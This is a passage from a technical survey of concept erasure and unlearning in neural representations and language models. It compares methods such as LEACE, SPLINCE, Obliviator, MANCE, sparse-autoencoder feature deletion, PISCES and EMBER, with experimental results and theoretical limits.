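| The same, with a linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, with a linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, with a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

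The second row shows that after LEACE, the vectors still reveal information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. A common privacy check would not detect this, because LEACE's AUROC of 0.804 in the first row is lower than the 0.886 obtained by predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone. The same check would make TC-LEACE look leakier than LEACE, although the two hardly differ in conditional leakage.

TC-LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit it, linear probes cannot predict the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis. By design, it leaves the tube predictable from the diagnosis, and this recovers about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear pneumothorax probe lost under LEACE. It needs labels for both the task and the concept, and enough examples of every combination. Only 170 X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, so the estimate of one of the two directions is poor. On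 CelebA, TC-LEACE helped mainly with strongly correlated attributes, and its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Another method, already proposed for medical images, made the leakage worse. It subtracts from each vector the part that a regression predicts from the protected attribute. With one two-class attribute, this is the class-mean subtraction described earlier as the smallest edit when every label is known. The means of X-rays with and without a tube differ partly because the diagnoses differ, so subtracting the whole difference shifts X-rays with a tube away from those without one that share the same diagnosis. Across three image models, this raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited vectors.

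Removing nonlinear information as well would not solve the problem. Suppose the task label and the concept are independent coin flips, and the edited vector records only whether they match. The vector alone contains no information about the concept, but the vector and the task label together determine it. The researchers also prove that if the task and concept are correlated, any vector that is fully independent of the concept and still useful for the task must have conditional leakage.

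A similar argument applies to taxonomies. Suppose an edit linearly erases "animal" against "plant" but leaves "mammal" linearly readable. Animals as a whole then have the same mean as plants, but mammals have a different one. The mean of the other animals must therefore lie on the opposite side of the plant mean from the mammals. A linear probe trained only on birds, fish and plants can still distinguish the animals from the plants.

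### Keeping the covariance with a task

Equal means leave an eraser free to choose where the hidden states end up, and LEACE uses this freedom to make the smallest edit. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use it to protect a task. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest edit *P* that satisfies two conditions on centred data:

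*P* Cov(*h*, *z*) = 0 and *P* Cov(*h*, *y*) = Cov(*h*, *y*).

Here *z* is the concept and *y* is the task label. The first condition gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between the hidden state and the task label unchanged. This is possible unless the task label and the concept covary with the same direction.

In the earlier example with two coins, SPLINCE has to change the hidden state more than LEACE does to preserve its covariance with the task. The hidden state is (*x*₁, *x*₂), where *x*₂ is one coin and *x*₁ is the sum of both, and the concept is the other coin. Suppose the task is to predict the sum, whose covariance with the hidden state is (2, 1). LEACE sends (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (*x*₂, *x*₂), which changes this covariance to (1, 1). SPLINCE sends it to (2*x*₂, *x*₂), which keeps the covariance at (2, 1), but the mean squared change to the hidden state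 is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

SPLINCE keeps the covariance by amplifying the information that survives. SPLINCE and LEACE both retain only *x*₂, so a new probe can learn no more from one edit than from the other. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if someone retrains a linear classifier without regularisation, its predictions are the same after any two projections that remove the same directions. On the chest X-rays, the AUROCs of retrained linear probes after SPLINCE and LEACE were within 0.009 of each other.

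The choice matters for readouts that stay fixed, such as the output layer of a language model. Holstege and colleagues suggest using SPLINCE there, for example to remove gender bias while keeping grammatical gender. But preserving covariance doesn't always preserve accuracy. In the coin example, a fixed readout that uses the first coordinate as its prediction of the sum has a mean squared error of 1 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE also can't prevent conditional leakage, because it makes the class means equal while keeping the task readable, and together these make such leakage unavoidable.

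### Kernel methods

Early attempts at nonlinear erasure used kernels, functions that compare two vectors as if each were a longer list of features. A quadratic kernel, for instance, implicitly adds the products of all pairs of coordinates. Linear erasure in the expanded space then removes differences in these products as well as in the original coordinates.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) found that kernelized erasure worked reasonably well against a reader that used the same kernel, but readers with a different kernel, and small neural networks, could still recover gender. These readers may use features that the eraser didn't check. For example, suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average 0, and their squares both average 2, so an eraser that compares only those averages would find nothing to remove. A reader that uses cubes could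 still tell the classes apart, because the cubes average 2 in the first class and −2 in the second.

Matching the entire distribution across classes would close this gap. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection to do this, keeping only a chosen number of dimensions. The fewer dimensions it kept, the harder it was for nonlinear probes to recover the concept. Strong linear signals interfered with nonlinear erasure unless erasure was done in stages.

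### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that kernel erasers fail because they block only linear readers in the expanded space, where a reader can still apply another nonlinear function. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder whose output should resist any smooth function a reader might apply.

It relies on a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For two variables, HSIC considers pairs of smooth functions, one of each variable, and measures how strongly their values rise and fall together. It adds up the squared strengths of these relationships. With a suitable kernel, the total is zero only if the two variables are independent. Obliviator repeats two steps:

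1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the output's HSIC with the original vectors high. If task labels are available, the encoder also keeps the HSIC with those high.
2. Select functions of the output that are informative about the task or the original vectors but don't covary with the concept, and pass their values to the next round.

Changing the vectors gradually lets the second step make useful information accessible again before the next round of erasure can discard it. Akbari and colleagues applied the method to gender in biographies and race in tweets, with race labels inferred from dialect. They continued until the most accurate of several nonlinear probes performed close to chance. In the same tests on BERT, the best earlier methods left probe accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

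The guarantee applies only if the HSIC reaches zero over the whole population, and training on a sample cannot ensure that. Erasure also reduces task accuracy somewhat, and biased samples reduce it further. When Akbari and colleagues made one dialect more common among happy tweets and the other among sad ones, removing race also removed more information about sentiment. This is expected, because the sample makes race and sentiment look more closely related than they are.

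### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit the damage by restricting where an edit can move a hidden state. They assume that the hidden states of real inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An edit that leaves this surface produces a vector unlike any the model normally computes, which may damage other concepts. MANCE therefore moves hidden states along the surface:

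1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and find the direction in which each hidden state most affects its prediction.
2. Find the nearest unedited hidden states, and use the main directions in which they vary as a local approximation of the surface.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies in this approximation, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
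4. Reduce the hidden state's component along the result, but move it by no more than a set fraction of its average distance from its neighbours.
5. Repeat, and retrain the probe every eight rounds to find what remains.

A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE, then a second closed-form edit that removes the largest differences in variance between the classes. Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings. In 39 of these, they paired 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The other 80 used facial attributes from CelebA.

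To compare methods fairly, they limited how much each could reduce a probe's accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender. The table covers the 39 language settings. Leakage is a new neural probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always choosing the most common class, in percentage points. The "At chance" columns show how many settings within the limit had leakage of at most half a point.

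| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |

The last row supports the manifold idea. Without the constraint, edits of similar average size left more leakage and exceeded the damage limit more often. But the constraint may not explain the whole difference, because the unconstrained version also used one step size for every hidden state, whereas MANCE++ chose a step size for each. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because another table in the paper shows Obliviator staying within the limit in only 13 settings, not 39.

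Gender was the hardest of the three concepts. With a limit of five points, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. Linear methods had already removed sycophancy, so MANCE had nothing to add. The sycophancy result is some evidence that intangible concepts don't always resist removal, although it comes from a single dataset.

MANCE takes about eight minutes to erase gender, compared with a few seconds for LEACE, but its edited vectors keep their original size and can go back into the model, which isn't always true of Obliviator's. MANCE doesn't guarantee complete erasure. The probes that guide and test its edits are both small neural networks, so a larger or different probe might find information they miss.

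AI agents have also designed erasers. They were given the same experimental constraints as existing methods and a numerical score to improve, and they found algorithms that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes without causing more damage. These erasers need testing against new probes too, because the search selects algorithms that defeat the probes used to compute the score.

### Rebuilding the hidden state from everything except the concept

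*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) starts from a condition under which nonlinear erasure would be complete. An encoder turns the original hidden state *X* into an erased vector *Z*, and a decoder rebuilds *X* from *Z* and the concept *C*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the HSIC between *Z* and *C*. If the decoder can rebuild *X* only when given *C*, *Z* should contain everything except the concept.

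The proof is short. The hidden state determines the concept, so

I(*X*; *Z*) = I(*C*; *Z*) + I(*X*; *Z* | *C*).

If *Z* is independent of *C*, the first term on the right is zero. If the reconstruction is perfect, *Z* and *C* together determine *X*, so the second term equals H(*X* | *C*). This is its maximum, so no other vector independent of *C* could retain more information about *X*.

The theorem describes an ideal result, which training may not reach. It also assumes that everything else in the hidden state is independent of the concept. Gender and profession violate this assumption, because some professions employ more women than others. In simulations, small violations caused only small losses.

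On the biographies, the method reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender to about 56%, which the researchers treat as chance. The method used no profession labels, but a classifier could still identify the profession from BERT's erased vectors 74% of the time. At about the same level of gender leakage, the figure for Obliviator was 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. With a Llama model, the new method's profession accuracy was higher, about 81%, but probes could still identify gender 63% of the time, so the erasure was less complete.

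The erased vector *Z* can't replace a hidden state directly, but the decoder can turn it into a vector of the original size to put back into the model. If every input is decoded with the same concept value, the decoded vectors depend only on *Z*, so they are independent of the concept if *Z* is. Each one resembles a hidden state with that value, such as "non-toxic", rather than one with no value.

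### The limits of perfect erasure

The limit in that proof applies to every eraser. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a vector with no information about the concept can retain at most H(*X* | *C*) bits about the original. If an edit keeps *u* bits about the original, at least *u* − H(*X* | *C*) of them must be about the concept. The bound derived earlier for parent and child concepts has the same form.

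The paper also gives a case in which an eraser can reach the limit. Suppose there are finitely many hidden states, each belonging to one class, and the classes have the same list of probabilities. The eraser can then pair equally likely states from different classes and map each pair to its own new vector. For example, if four states are equally likely, with *x*₁ and *x*₂ in one class and *x*₃ and *x*₄ in the other, sending *x*₁ and *x*₃ to one point and *x*₂ and *x*₄ to another removes the concept completely and keeps one of the original two bits.

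This is the best possible result in terms of bits, but the bit may not be useful. If the states are "mammal", "bird", "tree" and "flower", the eraser might merge mammals with trees and birds with flowers. Someone shown a mammal's erased representation would then know only that the input is a mammal or a tree, unless they had already been told it is an animal. Any pairing with matching probabilities satisfies the theorem, because the theorem is only about the number of bits, not their meaning.

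When the classes have different probabilities, this construction does not reach the limit. The eraser needs a partly random mapping, and finding the best one is computationally hard, although a fast approximation comes close. For real hidden states, the distributions also have to be estimated from samples. The researchers tested their method on gender in word vectors and on religion in online comments. It leaked less information about the erased concept than earlier erasers did, and it kept about as much other information as the nonlinear ones.

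A good edit may also exist without anyone being able to find it. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader without other damage, because erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, a hidden state could contain the concept in encrypted form. A reader with the key could decode it, but an eraser without the key couldn't tell it from noise. The conjecture makes an exception for data from a process that is known in detail, because an engineer might then cut the link through which the concept enters.

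The experiments with Obliviator, MANCE and the encoder-decoder method don't refute this conjecture, because they used particular probes and the conjecture concerns every possible reader. Encryption is unlikely to hide concepts that affect a model's behaviour, since the later layers have to decode whatever they use. It might matter more if developers erased a concept throughout training. The LEACE paper raises the possibility that training would then find a completely nonlinear way to encode the concept, which the eraser couldn't remove.

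### Why success with gender may not carry over to "animal"

Most of these experiments erased attributes such as gender, race, religion, part of speech or a facial feature. They treated each attribute as a flat set of labels, with no parent or child concepts to preserve. None of the nonlinear methods was tested on a taxonomy or on a relation between two things.

Akbari and colleagues found that removing gender preserved more information about profession in vectors from the more capable models, Llama and DeepSeek, than in vectors from BERT and GPT-2. When profession labels guided the erasure, the DeepSeek vectors lost only a little accuracy. The researchers attribute this to better disentanglement, meaning that the more capable models represent gender and profession more separately.

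The comparison alone is weak evidence for that explanation. The researchers inferred the disentanglement from the models' capability and didn't measure it separately. The models also differ in their training data and in the size of their vectors, which have 2,048 dimensions in Llama, 4,096 in DeepSeek, and 768 in BERT and GPT-2.

A more direct test is to reduce the entanglement and see what happens. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how entangled two concepts are by how much harder it becomes to read one after LEACE erases the other. They then train a transformation of the vectors to reduce this interference before applying existing erasers. At similar levels of leakage, this raised task accuracy for the worst-affected group by an average of 21.89 percentage points. Entanglement therefore seems to cause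 part of the damage, and engineers can reduce it.

Erasure methods can reduce damage to other concepts only as far as the relations between the concepts allow. A model can represent gender and profession separately, since a nurse can be a man or a woman, but every mammal is an animal, so no rearrangement of the hidden states can keep "mammal" fully readable and hide "animal". The CelebA tests of MANCE++ suggest that limiting the damage gets harder as concepts become more closely related. With a damage limit of one percentage point, MANCE++ could erase 39 of the 40 attributes when the controls were the attributes least correlated with the target, but only 19 when they were the most correlated, such as lipstick and heavy make-up for "male". Even these attributes are less closely related than "mammal" and "animal", because some men wear lipstick.

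Linear erasure can fail to remove a relation, while perfect erasure can remove much of the other information too. As shown earlier, LEACE changes nothing when the true pairs are (France, Paris) and (Italy, Rome) and the false ones are (France, Rome) and (Italy, Paris). If all four are equally likely, identifying a pair takes two bits, one of which is whether the pair is true. Perfect erasure can therefore keep at most one bit. It could keep the country and remove the city, or the reverse, but it can't keep both, because anyone who knew the capitals could then tell whether the pair was true.

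## Concepts spread over features, layers and weights

Erasing a concept from one hidden state leaves the weights unchanged, so later layers can compute the concept again unless the developer erases it there too. The developer can instead edit the parts of the model that represent the concept, but this works only if they find all of those parts.

### Features with holes

Sparse autoencoders can identify such parts without labels. The encoder turns a hidden state *h* into a list *f* of feature activations, and the decoder adds up the vectors of the active features:

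*f* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), *ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The function σ sets low values to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and feature activity, so only a few dozen of the thousands of features are typically active for any one token. Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it. They delete a concept by setting its feature to zero, which subtracts that feature's vector from the hidden state.

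*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that taxonomies cause problems for this method. One is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, one feature responded to tokens starting with a capital L and another to tokens starting with a lowercase l. A developer who notices the split can delete both. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and seems to work. However, it stays inactive on some cases that a more specific feature covers.

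Suppose a quarter of all inputs mention an animal and a twentieth mention a dog. Let *p* be the vector for "animal" and *d* the vector for what distinguishes dogs, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Dogs then have the hidden state *p* + *d*, other animals have *p*, and everything else has zero. Two dictionaries can reconstruct all of this perfectly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
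|---|---|---|
| Vector of the "animal" feature | *p* | *p* |
| Active on | all animals | all animals except dogs |
| Vector of the "dog" feature | *d* | *p* + *d* |
| Average number of active features | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Training favours absorption because it needs fewer active features. If a developer deletes the "animal" feature, dogs keep the hidden state *p* + *d*, so a fifth of the animal inputs are untouched. The mean hidden state is then (*p* + *d*)/5 for animals and zero for everything else, so a linear probe can still detect animals. LEACE would account for the dogs if they were labelled as animals. Deleting the "dog" feature too would remove *p*, but also what distinguishes dogs. The precise fix is to subtract *p* from the "dog" feature's vector, which requires knowing *p* from another source, such as a probe.

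Chanin and colleagues traced a case in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 detects tokens that start with S fairly well, but it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and its variants, is active instead. Its vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S words, so it adds about as much of that direction to the hidden state. Switching off feature 1085 affected the model's answer about the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085's vector, switching the feature off had no significant effect.

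In artificial data, the autoencoder recovered features perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another, as "dog" occurs only alongside "animal". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over. All the language-model tests used the first letters of words, so the rate for categories of meaning is unknown.

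### Dictionaries built for hierarchies

Absorption can also change what a feature means. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and the name "Lily" in a small model trained on children's stories. In a larger dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. Deleting the general feature from the larger dictionary to remove gender would therefore have left "Lily" represented as female.

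They remedy this by training several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next. Each must reconstruct the hidden state using only its own features. In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only "animal". If that feature is inactive on dogs, the reconstruction of *p* + *d* is zero and the squared error is 2. If it is active, the error is 1, so the training loss now penalizes the hole.

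On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active features per token, nesting reduced the absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05. Reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

Bussmann and colleagues also ran two deletion tests. In the first, they trained classifiers on data in which two attributes went together, such as being a nurse and being a woman, then deleted the features for the unwanted attribute and checked whether the classifier got better at the intended task. In the second, they deleted the features for one class and checked whether only the classifier for that class got worse. The nested dictionaries did better than six other designs on both tests, so they make deletion more precise. But the researchers didn't delete a parent concept and check its children in either test, and the scores came from classifiers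 trained before the deletion, so a new probe might still find the deleted concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run, so what a developer deletes may depend on which dictionary they use.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead, using an older algorithm called matching pursuit. The encoder picks the feature whose vector best matches the hidden state, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. The remainder is always perpendicular to the feature just subtracted, which suits a geometry where parent concepts are perpendicular to what distinguishes their children. On artificial trees with similar sibling concepts, this was the only design tested, nested dictionaries included, that both kept the levels separate and preserved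 the similarities between siblings.

Matching pursuit alone does not rule out absorption. If a dictionary contains *p*, *d* and the combined vector (*p* + *d*)/√2, their inner products with a dog's hidden state are 1, 1 and √2. The encoder would pick the combined vector and finish in one step. Whether absorption occurs therefore depends on which vectors training puts in the dictionary. The paper's main experiments test how well the dictionary recovers structure and do not establish whether deletion becomes more complete.

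*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* describes a third design, in which each general feature has its own small dictionary of specific features that operates only when the general feature is active. The design represents "corgi" as "dog" plus what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. A developer could use this structure to choose explicitly between two deletions. Switching off "dog" before the small dictionary runs would also remove every breed. Subtracting only the "dog" vector would leave the part specific to corgis, which still implies a dog. The paper evaluates reconstruction and interpretability. The hierarchies it finds are looser than a taxonomy. For example, one "marriage" feature has "divorce" and "engagement" beneath it, though neither is a kind of marriage.

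### PISCES: editing concepts in the weights

PISCES, a method that Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, uses sparse autoencoders to edit the weights instead of the hidden states. It targets the MLPs, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time and that seems to store much of a model's factual knowledge. An MLP's output is a weighted sum,

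MLP(*h*) = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where the vectors *v*ᵢ are fixed in the weights and the activations *a*ᵢ depend on the text. One vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting whole vectors would be imprecise. PISCES edits them in four steps:

1. Take sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs, and multiply each feature's vector by the unembedding matrix. This shows which tokens the feature makes more or less likely.
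2. Keep the features whose tokens match the concept. For the culture of Greece, the researchers kept a feature that promoted "Greek" and "Greece" and rejected one that also promoted "Italians" and "Egyptians".
3. Pass each *v*ᵢ through the encoder, and select the vectors in which a chosen feature is strong.
4. Set that feature to a negative value, decode the result, and write it back into the weights.

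The third step limits the edit because every reconstruction adds a small error, and the errors would accumulate if PISCES rewrote all the vectors.

The researchers erased 11 concepts, one at a time, from small chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. To test whether the edited models could relearn a concept, they trained them on text about it, after removing sentences that might answer the test questions. The table shows each score as a percentage of the unedited model's score, with Gemma first and Llama second. ELM trains a small set of added weights to change what the model writes about the concept, and MEMIT edits individual facts in the MLPs. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

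| Method | The concept | Similar topics | MMLU | The concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |

Before relearning, PISCES leads the best alternative by less than the margin of error. Its main advantage appears after relearning, when the Llama models edited with other methods have recovered almost all their original accuracy. Even so, PISCES leaves enough knowledge behind for half to two thirds of the original accuracy to return.

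The 11 concepts were Harry Potter, ancient Rome, the Republic of Ireland, the culture of Greece, baseball, golf, gambling, guns, cannabis, pornography and uranium. These are named entities and topics, and none is a relation. The autoencoder represented some of them better than others. For uranium, every feature the researchers found stood for something other than uranium itself, such as "nuclear" in general, and the edited Gemma kept 36.8% of its accuracy. Pornography had no well-matched features either, and Gemma kept 40%. For golf, all nine features matched, and Gemma kept 3.8%. Across the concepts, Gemma tended to keep less accuracy when the features matched better (correlation −0.72). A dictionary can therefore lack features for a specific concept as well as for a general one, and the developer then has to edit the features of the broader parent concept or leave the specific concept in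 place.

Of the 11 concepts, "guns" is the closest to an ordinary parent concept, with rifles and pistols below it. Erasing it reduced Gemma's accuracy on guns to 8%, but accuracy on similar topics fell to 64.5% and MMLU to 84.9%, the lowest MMLU score of the 11. The edit also involved the most features, 17, and erasing concepts with more features tended to remove more general knowledge. Broad concepts may therefore be harder to erase without damaging other knowledge. But erasing baseball involved 13 features and hardly affected MMLU, so one broad concept is weak evidence for this.

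A later test found that PISCES hides some knowledge without removing it, so the edited model could still recognise many answers that it could no longer produce. On eight of the concepts, the edited Llama answered 5.3% of open questions correctly, down from 74.5%. When it could choose from four options, it was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% before the edit and 25% for guessing.

### EMBER: adding the token embeddings

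That test comes from Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, who argue that methods like PISCES overlook the embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. The embedding of "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter, and editing the MLPs doesn't change it. Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings and is meant to accompany an edit of the MLPs:

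1. Collect 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones from Wikipedia, and put the embeddings of all their tokens in a matrix *E*, one column per token.
2. Approximate *E* by a product *ZY*. The columns of *Z* are features, and *Y* records how much of each feature a token contains. Each feature may apply to only 1% of the tokens.
3. Keep features that are on average more than twice as strong in tokens found only in the concept's sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then checks that the tokens point specifically to the concept.
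4. Subtract the chosen features from the tokens found only in the concept's sentences:

*e*ₜ ← *e*ₜ − *δ* Σᵢ *Y*ᵢₜ*z*ᵢ

Here *e*ₜ is the embedding of token *t*, the sum covers the chosen features *z*ᵢ, and *δ* is the strength of the edit. With *δ* = 1, the edit removes exactly the part that the factorisation attributes to the concept.

EMBER uses a factorisation instead of sparse autoencoders, which worked badly on embeddings. For Harry Potter, a published autoencoder found themes such as magic and witchcraft, whereas the factorisation found a cluster of names that included Hogwarts and Dumbledore. Autoencoders trained on the embeddings themselves found more of the concepts, but deleting their features still removed much less knowledge than EMBER did.

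Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts: the 11 from PISCES plus artificial intelligence, COVID-19, Halloween, heroin, Nazism, Valentine's Day and World War II. They combined EMBER with RMU, with CRISP and with SNMF. CRISP trains a model to suppress autoencoder features that are active on the concept's text. SNMF is their own MLP edit, based on a similar factorisation. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama answered correctly. All columns except "Open questions" use multiple choice.

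| Method | The concept | Open questions | Similar topics | The concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 67.1 | 92.4 | – |
| RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 78.0 | 70 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 8.1 | 81.6 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 76 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 10.8 | 79.2 | 52 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 35 |

RMU alone reduces the model to guessing, but most of the knowledge returns after relearning. Adding EMBER hardly changes the score before relearning but lowers it afterwards from 70% to 47%. On Gemma, EMBER lowers the score after relearning from 56% to 47% with RMU and from 55% to 42% with CRISP. The embeddings therefore seem to help a model recover a concept. The comparison doesn't include a model that never knew the concept, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gain is new learning.

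The edits can affect one use of a word without affecting another. After the researchers removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. The edits did more damage to words that were more exclusive to the removed concept. After the removal of Valentine's Day, Llama still described the scent of a rose, but it defined "romance" only as a genre and broke down when asked for a romantic film.

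### More than subtraction

PISCES and EMBER both go beyond removing the concept's contribution and reverse its sign. PISCES sets the chosen features to between 4 and 50 times their largest value, with the opposite sign. EMBER's removal kept improving quickly until *δ* reached about 50. If a token contains one unit of a feature, subtracting 50 leaves −49. A linear probe on the embeddings could then pick out the edited tokens more easily than before, which would count as leakage by the standard of linear erasure.

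The control experiments support this reading. Suslik and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the same tokens with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which deletes everything specific to each token. Llama still answered 69.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the concept, compared with 45.8% after EMBER alone. They conclude that the direction of an edit matters. Because fully deleting the tokens' content had less effect than EMBER, the result also suggests that much of EMBER's effect comes from pushing the embeddings away from the concept. A large push may take more training to undo, which could explain part of the resistance to relearning.

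EMBER also leaves some copies of the information in the model. It does not edit the unembedding vectors because even small changes to them badly damaged the model's text. Gemma normally uses the same vectors for input and output, so someone with access to the edited model could copy the intact output vectors back to the input. EMBER edits English tokens, so the concept may also remain available through other languages.

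### Concepts without words of their own

Even narrow concepts spread over many of the features that SNMF found. In Llama, an average of 90 MLP features per concept, across the layers, passed the check on the tokens that activated them, compared with 2.6 in the embeddings. The nine concepts with proper names, such as Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland, average 68 MLP features, while the nine with ordinary names, such as guns, baseball and artificial intelligence, average 112. In Gemma, the averages are 19 and 37. These differences hint that categories are more spread out than individual things, though the counts also depend on the sample sentences and on the language model that judged the features.

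General and relational concepts would be hard even to specify for these methods. EMBER edits only tokens that appear in the concept's sentences and not in the neutral ones. For "animal" or part-of, a neutral sample of Wikipedia would probably include many of the important words, such as "dog" and "contains", which would exempt them from editing. The final check also rejects broad features, such as "sport" when the target is basketball. This helps protect a broad concept when someone removes a narrower one, but doesn't help remove the broad concept itself.

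PISCES needs features that promote recognisable tokens. A feature for capital-of might promote Paris, Rome and Beijing, which a person could recognise as capitals, but a feature for "opposite of" could promote almost any word. PISCES also does not edit attention heads, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that these store knowledge too. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention heads handle relations such as synonyms.

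### Forgetting in a network with known circuits

In a large model, nobody can list everything that encodes a concept, so when a search finds no trace of one, it is hard to tell whether the concept was removed or the search missed it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two-layer networks small enough to read directly. Each network learns a logical formula made of clauses, which stand in for concepts. For example, it might have to output "true" if *x*₁ to *x*₄ are all true, or *x*₅ to *x*₈ are all true, and so on.

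The trained weights show how the network does this. Some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a clause and push the output towards "true" when the clause is satisfied. Others respond to stray variables and lower the output, which prevents false positives.

The researchers removed a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to detect the clause better, then subtracts the change in weights from the original network. Distillation trains a new network with random starting weights to imitate the original on data without the clause. They chose settings that stopped the network from detecting the target clause while preserving its ability to detect the others as far as possible.

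They then retrained each network and counted the rounds it took to detect 80% of inputs that satisfied the missing clause. The table gives the median for networks that recovered within 60 rounds. The second column compares the direction of the clause's weights before and after removal, in the neurons that detect clauses. A value of 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

| Method | Change in direction | Retrained on the missing clause | On all clauses | On other clauses only |
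|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | never | never |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector edit, the network no longer detects the clause, but its mechanism for doing so is almost intact. The measure ignores the size of the weights, so they could have shrunk. Training on unrelated clauses is often enough to restore detection. Distillation produces a different mechanism, and the network detects the clause again only when it trains on that clause alone.

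Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery from unrelated data. The removal might be so shallow that any small disturbance undoes it, or retraining might specifically reverse it. They measured how much of the weight change during retraining lay along the line of the original edit. For task vectors, the share averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. A random change would average about 0.42 for clauses of four variables, and less for longer ones, so the result favours reversal. The share would also be high if the weights had moved further in the direction of the edit, but the return of detection suggests that they moved back.

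The recovery measure counts only correct detections, so it would also rise if retraining made the network output "true" more often overall. Distilled networks didn't recover when trained on the other clauses, which is some evidence against this explanation. But their weights differ in so many ways that the comparison can't rule it out.

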